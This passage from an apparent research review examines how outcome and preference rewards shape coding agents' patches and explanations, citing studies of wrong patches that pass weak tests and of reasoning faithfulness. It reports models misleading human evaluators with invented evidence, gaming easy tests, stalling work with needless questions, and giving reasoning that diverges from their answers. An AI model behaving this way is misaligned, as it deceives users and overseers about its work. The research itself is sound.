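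On the under-tested tasks, 28.4% of passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. These tasks were chosen because their tests were weak, so the rates don't apply to the whole benchmark.

SWE-ABS gives a 2026 figure for how many passing patches fail stricter tests. It used a model to write tests for code near the developers' patch, then to write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then to write more tests to catch those patches. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

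The one-in-five estimate may be too high because some of the tests behind it could reject correct patches. According to Wu and colleagues, SWE-ABS found that some of its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' patches. It revised or removed those before the main evaluation, but others could remain. PatchDiff, another study that Wu and colleagues review, ran all of the developers' tests instead of the benchmark's selection on 877 passing patches from three systems, and 68 (7.8%) failed. It also compared how each patch and the developers' version behaved on generated inputs, and found suspicious differences in 260 of the 877. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. An older manual analysis, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found an intermediate rate, with 12.75% of one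 agent's patches passing despite being wrong.

These are all benchmark figures, and the argument concerns training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) treats the tests in a training set as labels that can be wrong in both directions. A wrong patch that earns the reward can stall or derail learning. If the tests refuse some correct patches, training favors whichever patches happen to match details that the bug report never mentioned. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts the first kind of error in two public collections of agent sessions, SWE-smith and NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, and on a newer leaderboard that happens to share DeepSWE's name:

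| Passing patches from | Source | Checked | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 agents, SWE-bench Verified | SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Three systems, SWE-bench Verified | PatchDiff, in Wu and colleagues | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| SWE-smith training sessions | *Auditing Reward Hackability* | 5,016 | 324 (6.5%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces v2.0 training sessions | *Auditing Reward Hackability* | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |
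| Top five models, DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard | *Auditing Reward Hackability* | 1,344 | 12 (0.9%) |

The methods differ too much to rank these sets precisely, and the counts of confirmed errors probably miss some. But the low figures for the newer sets suggest that tests don't have to be as leaky as SWE-bench Verified's.

None of these percentages settles which way training pushes, because that depends on the pass rates $m$ of symptom patches and $r$ of root-cause fixes. An audit counts the wrong patches among those that passed, and this also depends on how often the agents tried each kind. If a share $s$ of all edits are symptom patches, then among passing patches

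$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}}=\frac{s\,m}{(1-s)\,r}$$

SWE-ABS implies that about 20% of passing patches are wrong, or one for every four right ones. For simplicity, the following estimates count every wrong patch as a symptom patch. If half of all edits were symptom patches, they would pass only a quarter as often as root-cause fixes, and training would favor the root-cause fix. If a tenth were, they would pass 2.25 times as often, and training would favor the symptom patch. The 20% figure is consistent with both cases. Distinguishing them would require classifying the failed attempts too, but the audits start from patches that passed.

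### Where explanations get their form

Coding models explain bugs fluently, so if they don't learn this from the tests, they must learn it from something else. One source is pretraining data, which for the Qwen Team includes code reviews and pull requests. The people who wrote these usually had some reason to get the cause of a bug right, because colleagues would act on what they wrote.

The Qwen Team had an older Qwen model rewrite web pages as clean, structured documents for training, which raised the score on one coding benchmark from 54.4 to 63.1. The tidy layout of a model's explanations may therefore partly reflect the way the older model formats text.

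Demonstrations teach the form of a diagnosis more directly. Li and colleagues asked Claude to identify the relevant code, explain the root cause and justify the fix, and they kept only the examples whose patches passed every test, about 35% of them. Like the Qwen Team's execution check, this filter lets a false diagnosis through if the patch works. DeepSWE skipped demonstrations and went straight to reinforcement learning, so it must have started with Qwen3-32B's way of explaining things.

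Preference judgments make a model's answers more polished. The Qwen Team's judging model ranks several answers to each request, and the ranking determines what the new model learns from. The team reports gains in consistent style, clear and professional language, and anticipating what the user will need next. Factual accuracy is also one of the judging criteria, but the team doesn't report a gain in it.

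Preference training makes explanations more readable, but it can make them more accurate only as far as the judge checks them. Suppose two explanations of the invoice bug are equally well written, but one blames `parse_price` and the other blames the addition in `invoice_total`. A judge who traces the code will prefer the true one, while a judge who only reads the explanations has no reason to and will choose the false one if it is a little clearer.

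### The 2024 experiment on misleading evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about a story and to write short programs. Their results seemed to show that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training, makes models better at convincing people without making them more correct.

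The programming half did not use a preference model because the researchers had too few human judgments to train one. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked a program by running two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers imitated this by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest of the problem's tests, out of an average of 34. Ten students then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on any inputs they chose.

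After the model's training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. This happened even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The wrong programs now tended to pass those tests and were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for passing all the tests, correctness improved, and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

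This half of the experiment is more useful as evidence about weak tests. A model rewarded on two easy tests learned to pass easy tests, including ones it had never seen. The students saw the programs without explanations, so this half shows nothing about persuasive prose.

The story questions are more relevant to explanations, because the model had to argue for its answer and a preference model scored the argument. With a general-purpose preference model, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model invented quotations and statistics to support its choices.

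*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, reported serious errors in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The preference model never received the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right, not for reaching the correct answer. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll reran the version that used the general-purpose preference model, restoring the missing text and switching to a newer Llama model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment.

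Fluri, Chandna and Carroll found milder problems in the programming half and did not rerun the training. The original code had cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense programs. This puts the readability finding in doubt. The finding about easy tests seems safer, though the numbers could shift in a clean rerun. They didn't repeat the human evaluations either, and they accept that training on human approval can in principle teach a model to mislead.

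The rerun gives some reason for optimism about judges. When the preference model had the information needed to check an answer, it rewarded correct answers often enough for the model being trained to learn. The original setup still shows what happens when the judge cannot check. A judge who sees only the conversation may well be unable to check an answer about a bug in a large project.

### Commercial recipes with broader rewards

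Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trained Composer 2 on top of Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main reward for the quality of the solution and what Cursor calls auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor also penalized bad habits, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It watched for new habits during training and added rewards to correct some of them. One new habit was leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments.

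This changes the result for the work report. Suppose the total reward is $R(e)+\lambda\,g(s)$, where $g(s)$ is a score for the report $s$ and $\lambda$ is its weight. The report's part of the gradient used to be zero. Now it is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(s)-\bar g)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x,d,e)\big]$$

where $\bar g$ is the average score of the reports that the model might write after the same diagnosis and edit. Training now pushes reports steadily towards whatever $g$ rewards. If $g$ measures tone and brevity, reports become pleasant and short. They become more accurate only if $g$ depends on accuracy.

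Cursor publishes one ingredient of such a score exactly. It subtracts a penalty for effort,

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of the tokens and steps in the rollout, including the tokens of the final message. The constants $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Cursor doesn't give their values, but $k=1$ and $q=0.5$ show the idea. The first 3 units of effort then cost 2.0, while 3 more units after 99 cost only 0.3. A wordy report is therefore expensive after a quick fix and cheap after a long session. Cursor had also removed GRPO's division by length, as had DeepSWE's developers, so here the pressure on length is deliberate.

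Composer 2 also writes a kind of explanation that the code reward can improve. When a session grows too long for the model's memory, the model summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. Like a diagnosis, the summary influences later edits, and the model has little choice but to rely on it because the earlier text is gone. A summary that leaves out an important fact leads to worse edits, and because the final reward applies to summaries too, training discourages such omissions.

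The main gap in the report is that Cursor does not say what assigns the communication reward, what the criteria are or how much weight they carry. The grader might check that a message matches the edits, or only that it is short and polite. The follow-up announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, says that Cursor improved the model's communication style and that existing benchmarks don't capture this well. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the newer model's rewards covered success, brevity and elegance, and Cursor has not disclosed the model's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data.

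Cursor's users also do some of the grading. According to a daily.dev summary of one of Cursor's posts, the company turns real sessions into reward signals and retrains the model every five hours or so. For an earlier version, Composer 1.5, users kept slightly more of the agent's edits afterwards and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A user's reaction depends partly on what the agent told them, so this signal probably grades the explanation along with the code. But it reflects what the user believed at the time, so it doesn't capture later failures, such as a customer getting the wrong refund next month. The model also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, apparently because an edit it never made could not count against it.

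Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead trained SWE-1.5 on tasks that used three kinds of grading, often together: ordinary tests, rubrics for "code quality and approach", and an agent that opens the finished product in a browser and tries its features. Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that models rewarded only by tests have no incentive to write good code and end up writing verbose programs full of unnecessary error handling. Human experts also tried to get past the graders, and after several rounds they had exposed many gaps in the tests.

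These additions mostly strengthen the grading of the edit. A grader with a rubric for approach could mark down the comma patch in `invoice_total` even though the invoice test passes, which would help catch poor edits that weak tests miss. The grader could do this without reading the diagnosis. Teo and colleagues don't publish the rubrics, say whether the grader reads the agent's prose, or mention a score for explanations.

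Cognition's later posts treat the experience of using the model as a separate training target. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, report that more reinforcement learning had made their model overthink and check its own work too much. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE 1.6*, say they then trained the final version for user experience and capability together. This fits the idea that a model's prose drifts as a side effect of training on code until someone scores the prose too.

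In the open recipes, explanations are largely ungraded during reinforcement learning on bug fixing. The rewards cover the patch, the format and sometimes the length, so a correct diagnosis adds no reward unless it leads to a better patch. Preference judges read explanations at an earlier stage of training, but they have limited means of checking them.

The phrase is too strong for commercial models, because Cursor scores communication when training Composer 2, and Anthropic has coding environments in which a model does the grading. But neither Cursor nor Cognition describes a reward for correctly diagnosing the bug or for a report that matches what the agent did. If Cursor's communication score ignores accuracy, it could widen the split between explanation and edit by rewarding reports that read well whether or not they are right.

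## Does rewarding only the answer keep a model's reasoning tied to it?

An outcome reward can improve a diagnosis only if the diagnosis affects the edit that follows it. Researchers can test for this influence by cutting or altering a model's reasoning and checking whether its answer changes. Most of the controlled experiments use puzzles, games or questions about pictures, where answers are short and easy to compare. The experiments that measure reasoning before and after training involve almost no code, so their results apply to coding agents only by analogy.

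### Two measurements of reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant on multiple-choice questions and tested whether its answers changed. Yu and colleagues turned this idea into a score to track during training in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

They call the score Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. Suppose a model writes $T$ tokens of reasoning and then gives an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning after $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its original answer. With the full reasoning, that probability is $p_T$. The score is the average difference between the two over all possible cuts:

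$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T),\qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,r)=h\!\left(\tfrac{p+r}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(h(p)+h(r)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The function $h(p)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. If a model gives its answer a 10% chance until halfway through the reasoning and 90% from then on, each cut in the first half contributes about 0.53 bits and each cut in the second half contributes nothing, so CIR is about 0.27. If the model gives the answer a 90% chance before the reasoning starts and throughout it, CIR is zero.

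The other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning or SR, is meant to show whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, which leaves a text $t'$. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads $t'$ twice, with the question $q$ and without it, and says each time what answer the reasoning leads to:

$$\mathrm{SR}=\mathbf{1}\big[a_{\text{with }q}=a_{\text{without }q}\big]$$

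Here $a$ is the reader's answer, and SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. If removing the question changes the answer, the reasoning is incomplete.

Neither score measures whether the reasoning is true. CIR partially tests faithfulness, because reasoning that has no effect on the answer can't have produced it, but reasoning that does affect the answer can still misdescribe how the model reached it. SR compares two readings by the second model but never compares either with what the first model did, which matters for code. In the `parse_price` session, the diagnosis pointed clearly to `parse_price`, with or without the bug report, so it would probably get the maximum sufficiency score even though the agent edited `invoice_total`. CIR is more likely to expose this problem, because if the agent was going to delete the comma in `invoice_total` whatever it wrote, removing the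 diagnosis would not change the edit.

### Outcome training on 40 puzzles

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. The tasks include small sudokus, rotating a matrix and counting letters. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per question, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

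CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was largely fixed before its reasoning began. On some matrix puzzles, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a list of the operations to perform, with no intermediate results. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model of the same size gave only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, a phrase copied from the instructions.

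On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, both CIR and SR reliably improved. Where the gain was smaller, SR fell on 63% of tasks. Fifty points is probably not a real threshold, though, because both scores also rose in a case with a smaller gain. When the researchers trained the model on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics collection, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

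A better explanation seems to be that the model's answers stopped depending on its reasoning mainly on tasks it could do without reasoning. In a second training run on the same tasks, the model had to answer immediately, with no reasoning. On the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly did about 5 points better on average than the model that reasoned. On tasks where either score had ended high, the model that reasoned did 18 points better. We would expect this from the policy gradient, since a reward can't favor one line of reasoning over another if the answer is the same after both.

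Tasks that began with a high CIR or SR also tended to end with one, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. To test the effect of starting with good reasoning, Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked solutions as if for a student. They trained the small model to reproduce the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then applied the same reinforcement learning as before.

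| Worked solutions imitated first | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Both scores kept rising during reinforcement learning, although the reward still depended only on the answer. With more examples, accuracy also finished higher, at roughly 50% to 63% instead of 30%. This is good evidence against the strong version of the argument, that an outcome reward always disconnects a model's reasoning from its answer. If the model starts with reasoning that helps, the same reward can preserve and strengthen it.

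Larger models may also do better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally improved for a 7-billion-parameter one. These models are all tiny by current standards, and Yu and colleagues chose ones without earlier training in reasoning, so the counts of 19 and 17 tasks are weak evidence of how often a frontier model's reasoning becomes disconnected from its answer.

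The researchers also tried paying for the missing properties directly. They added one of the scores to the outcome reward, for example

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

With $\beta=1$, CIR and SR both rose while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Adding SR to the reward instead of CIR had a similar effect. A model could raise its SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

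The sample outputs show the limits of this success. In one puzzle, the task was to find how many swaps would turn a string of ones and zeros into an alternating pattern. The model trained with the CIR reward described a sensible-sounding method, filled two long lists with numbers that have no visible connection to the string, and answered 557. Its reasoning is specific and leads to the answer, but it is nonsense. A coding model trained with the same reward could presumably learn to write a detailed false diagnosis and then follow it faithfully.

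Another problem is that a model may come to depend on having some reasoning present, whatever its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) gives this as a likely reason why rewarding dependence on reasoning had no measurable effect on faithfulness in a model that can choose not to act. Truncation itself can also affect performance. In *Broken Chains* (2026), models sometimes did worse with half-finished reasoning than with none, so some of what CIR measures may be the effect of the interruption. A better control would replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length.

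### When the reasoning reaches one answer and the model gives another

A more direct check is to compare the conclusion in the reasoning with the final answer. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CORA* for four Qwen models that answer questions about images. They trained the models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers in the right format, and had GPT-5 compare reasoning and answer in about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training.

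Mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer persisted throughout training and often became more common. In these cases, the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning, which fits a reward that grades only the answer. After training, the best of the four models still had mismatches in 8% of its responses on a test of visual perception and 16% on a set of visual puzzles. The smallest model had mismatches in 100% of its responses on the same puzzles, but Cao and colleagues also count a response as a mismatch if its reasoning reaches no conclusion, which may explain much of that figure. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern on multiple-choice questions about video and mathematics, where plain GRPO raised accuracy but reduced the agreement between reasoning and answer.

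With an outcome reward, the answer can be better than the reasoning, as it usually was in these experiments, or worse, as in the `parse_price` session, where the diagnosis was better than the edit.

The nearest equivalent in code is predicting what a function will return. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward for the predicted value is the same whether a model tracks every variable correctly or loses track and guesses right. This point concerns the reward's design, not how often such guesses occur.

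### Knowing the right move and making another

The puzzle experiments test whether reasoning influences the answer. Related research tests whether a model acts on its reasoning when that reasoning is correct, which is closer to what happens when an agent finds the fault but then patches the symptom.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used a classic problem called a multi-armed bandit. A player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each with its own unknown average payout. A player who always presses the best button found so far may miss a better one. A standard strategy called upper confidence bound (UCB) solves this by giving each button a score equal to its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as the player presses the button more often, and an unpressed button gets an infinite score. The player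 always presses the button with the highest score.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and then act on them. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, and 87% of the calculations passed. After a correct calculation, however, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. It made what the researchers call the greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried, 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%.)

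Under the paper's definitions, a greedy choice counts as an error only if the model has never pressed the highest-scoring button. In these cases, the model had worked out that it should try a new button, then pressed a familiar one. This resembles a coding agent that traces a bug to a shared function but makes the kind of local edit it has seen many times before.

Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced this error. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 with rewards based on the payouts, and both versions lost less compared with an ideal player. With ten buttons, the smaller model tried 12 percentage points more of them after training. They describe this as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, before any such training. The evidence that the gap narrowed is therefore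 indirect, though the claim is plausible because trying more buttons is the opposite of the greedy error.

The payouts reward a player for acting on a correct calculation, because a player who ignores a better button earns less over 50 presses. The weak tests in the `parse_price` example reward a model for going against its correct reasoning, so the same kind of training would widen the gap between its reasoning and its answer.

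Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, did measure the gap before and after training. Their agent answers questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then carrying it out with search tools. They tested it on a bandit with three buttons, over 64 games of 50 presses each:

| | Correct reasoning | Correct reasoning and correct action | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 13.7% | 5.7% | 41.6% |
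| PaperGuide-7B, after training | 16.5% | 8.3% | 50.3% |

This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning generally separates what a model knows from what it does. It is more impressive because the agent trained on reading papers, not on bandits. But the improvement is modest. With three buttons, a player who presses at random would match its own correct reasoning a third of the time, and both models do only somewhat better than that.

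The training also used more than an outcome reward. The model first imitated complete sessions by a larger model, each with a plan that matched the actions. Then, during reinforcement learning, the plan earned its own reward, which was positive only if the final answer was correct and depended on how confidently the model had written the plan. Wang and colleagues don't report the bandit test for a version trained only by imitation, so the improvement could have come from either stage. Their result does support training a model on plans and actions that match, which is similar to what Yu and colleagues found with worked solutions.

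### How an action forms during reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a single model while it was deciding. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play a game on a nine-by-nine grid in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained small classifiers to read the model's position, and whether it had the key, from its internal activations. The output of these classifiers is an estimate $b$ of what the model believes about the state of the game. They also inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value each state, written $g$. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $T(s,a)$, the belief-action gap is the value lost by not choosing the best action given those beliefs:

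$$\text{gap}(a)=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning appears to bring the action closer to what the model already represents. The exact figures deserve some caution because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. Reasoning also didn't always suffice, since in three cases the paper describes, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that it blocked the way.

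Okcu and colleagues also cut off the reasoning at many points and asked the model for a move each time. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, so a good part of the reasoning came after the decision. In nearly every case where the model also stated a choice in words, the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

The text still strongly influenced the action. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different situation, it put a 60% to 67% probability on the move that matched that reasoning and only 13% to 17% on its original move. Adding one sentence that recommended the second-choice move changed the model's preference every time when its confidence was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% confident. So reasoning that continues after a decision may still matter, because different words at that point could have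 changed the outcome. The researchers didn't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether training strengthened or weakened this influence.

### How much of this carries over to fixing bugs

Bug fixing favors reasoning more than the puzzles do, because a model can rarely guess a patch from the bug report. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* with Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be turned on or off. On 328 real bugs from Python projects, the model fixed 3.5% without reasoning and 7.9% with it, and the difference was statistically significant in four of five runs. On one set of short programming exercises, where the instructions spell out what to write, its score rose only from 68.1% to 69.5% with reasoning, and the difference was not significant.

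Much of the extra text was diagnosis. The researchers labeled passages from the reasoning of four models. Of the passages on bug fixing, 46% explained the failure or located the faulty code, 37% planned a repair, and about 5% checked one. When a model moved from diagnosis to something else, it planned a repair next 80% of the time. One would expect this order if the diagnosis informs the edit, but the labels alone can't prove that it does.

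Huang and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and had Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning switched off, write a patch from what was left. Keeping only the first half caused no statistically significant drop in the share of bugs fixed, which stayed at 7.7% with Qwen's own reasoning and fell from 8.0% to 6.8% with reasoning from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But each run produced only about 25 fixes, so the test could easily miss a drop of several fixes. If the result holds up, it resembles the grid game, where the first half of the reasoning usually determined the action.

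These models wrote a patch in one go, and their prompts usually included the faulty function. An agent in a real project has to find that function first, so its edit depends even more on its earlier work. Without everything it had written and read before its first edit, the agent would have little information about which file to open. Its reasoning would therefore have a high CIR, and the collapse that Yu and colleagues saw on easy puzzles is unlikely to happen to a coding agent's working notes as a whole.

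The edit may depend much less on the explanation of the bug's cause, which is the part of the reasoning that matters most here. To patch `invoice_total`, an agent needs to find the function and notice the comma, but not to explain that `parse_price` stops at the first non-digit. An outcome reward can keep the search closely tied to the edit while the explanation drifts, since the tests may pass just as often without it. A single score for the whole session would hide this difference.

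Many coding models learn to imitate successful sessions before reinforcement learning. This is somewhat reassuring, because Yu and colleagues found that reasoning stayed useful when models imitated successful examples first. But their examples were solutions that o3-mini wrote to be easy to follow and check, whereas developers usually select coding sessions because the patch works. A model trained on those sessions could still learn to follow a correct diagnosis with a patch that fixes only the symptom.

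Researchers could test whether a coding agent's edit depends on its diagnosis by using the transplant from the grid game. They would stop the agent just before its first edit and replace its diagnosis with one that blames the addition in `invoice_total`, leaving everything else unchanged. The edit depends on the diagnosis if the agent now changes the addition, but not if it still deletes the comma. Repeating this before and after reinforcement learning, with weak tests and with strong ones, would show whether the reward had weakened that dependence. None of these experiments has yet measured this in a coding agent.

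## How often do a correct diagnosis and a correct fix come apart?

Comparing a code edit with a diagnosis is harder than comparing a puzzle answer with the reasoning before it, and most program repair researchers only count fixed bugs. A few also recorded some measure of the model's understanding. Their results fall roughly into four groups, depending on whether the diagnosis and the fix were each right or wrong.

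A "correct" fix may be one that passes the tests or, in a stronger sense, one that removes the fault. For diagnosis, researchers usually grade a proxy, such as whether the agent looked at the line the developers changed, rather than the diagnosis itself.

### One experiment with all four combinations

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, come closest to covering all four at once. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs with the developers' fixes and tests. The models had no tools and were given the functions that the developers had changed, so they didn't have to search the project for them.

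In one version of the task, the model also saw the failing tests and had to write both a patch and new tests for the same bug. A new test was valid if it failed on the buggy program and passed on the developers' fixed one. For example, a valid test for `parse_price` could call it with "2,500" and expect 2500. To write a valid test, a model needs a fair idea of which inputs trigger the bug and what the program should do with them, so a valid test is a reasonable stand-in for a correct diagnosis.

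Cai and colleagues report how often these tests were valid when the patch passed the developers' tests and when it failed them. Together with the overall rate, that is enough to work out the four combinations for two of the models, as shares of all the tests that each one wrote:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid test, passing patch | 18% | 27% |
| Valid test, failing patch | 16% | 22% |
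| Invalid test, passing patch | 18% | 22% |
| Invalid test, failing patch | 47% | 29% |

The test and the patch were both good or both bad 65% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 56% for GPT-5. If the two were unrelated, they would have matched about 54% and 50% of the time. By this measure, understanding a bug and fixing it are only weakly related.

The real link is probably stronger, because a test can be invalid for trivial reasons. Of 185 faulty tests that the researchers read, 64 did not compile, often because of a minor mistake such as a missing import, which is weak evidence of what the model understood. Another 46 left out the condition that triggers the bug, which is a real gap in understanding. For example, one bug in Mockito, a Java testing library, affected the comparison of an object with itself, but Claude's test only made comparisons involving null, which already worked. There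 is also some error in the other direction, because a model could produce a valid test by slightly changing the failing one it had seen.

The link between diagnosis and repair also depends on how the researchers test diagnosis. In another version of the task, the model had to predict which lines the failing tests would execute. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5 averaged 0.87 for bugs it went on to fix and 0.75 for bugs where its patch failed the tests, so a model can follow a program's execution fairly well and still not fix the bug. In a third version, the model had to pick the failing tests out of a long list, and GPT-5 averaged 0.61 for bugs it fixed and 0.21 for bugs it didn't.

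### The right place and the wrong fix

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair security bugs in C and C++ programs. They ran an existing agent, PatchAgent, ten times on each bug and analyzed the 24 bugs it never fixed. In 9 cases, it never found or examined the place that the developers had changed. In another 9, it examined the correct line and then edited somewhere else. These 9 may include a memory error in the spelling checker hunspell, which the paper describes separately, where PatchAgent identified the place to fix and then patched a nearby one. In the remaining 6 cases, it stayed on the correct line but kept writing patches that did not compile or did not stop the crash.

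PatchAgent therefore looked at the right line in 15 of 24 cases. The researchers chose these bugs because the agent had failed to fix them every time, so this proportion isn't a failure rate. The agent could also have looked at the right line without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

In these cases, unlike the `parse_price` session, every patch failed. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so an outcome reward would not have caused or corrected this kind of drift.

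*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to the constructed example. Its dataset contains 200 regression bugs, which appear when a change breaks something that used to work. In one of them, a line of Java wrote the nanoseconds of a timestamp into a text buffer one position too far along. The correct fix changes the number 30 to 29. GPT-4o found the exact line from the error message, but it replaced the whole calculation with the length of the buffer. That gives the right position only when `nanoSize` equals 9, as it does in the test. The patch passed, so it would have received the full outcome reward.

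Cai and colleagues provide the best counts of how often each kind of error occurs. Two of them independently read 812 repairs and compared each with the developers' fix. They judged 590 wrong, or 72.7%. (Some patches appear more than once, because a model that wrote several tests for a bug wrote only one patch.) Their categories, with some of the smaller ones combined, are:

| What was wrong with the repair | Number | Share of wrong repairs |
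|---|---|---|
| It changed code that did not cause the bug | 271 | 46% |
| It changed relevant code but took the wrong approach | 109 | 18% |
| It fixed only some of the affected places or cases | 52 | 9% |
| It took the right approach but got a condition or function call wrong, or added an unneeded check | 49 | 8% |
| It added a narrow special case that satisfied the tests | 12 | 2% |
| It did not compile | 90 | 15% |
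| Other | 7 | 1% |

In 222 of these repairs, or 38%, the model changed the right code in the wrong way. The 12 special cases are the clearest symptom patches. In one, a charting library crashed when it copied an empty time series. The developers rewrote the copying code to duplicate the underlying data properly, while Claude only added a check for empty series.

One of the partial fixes was for a bug in a data-conversion library that needed the same correction on two code paths. Claude's patch corrected only one. A model can explain such a fault correctly and still write a partial fix if it misses that the fault occurs in both places.

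### Wrong diagnoses

The largest group, the 271 repairs that changed code which did not cause the bug, is a count of wrong edits rather than wrong diagnoses. Cai and colleagues classified the patch and did not grade a written explanation, so a repair that changed the wrong code would be in this group even if the model had first described the true cause. For instance, the group would include the comma patch in `invoice_total`, which followed a correct diagnosis.

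Most of the 271 probably involve a misunderstanding. The models were given only functions that the developers had changed, so they could seldom patch a caller that didn't contain the bug. They usually picked the wrong part of a function that needed changing. For the same reason, the experiment probably understates how often an agent with access to a whole project would patch the caller.

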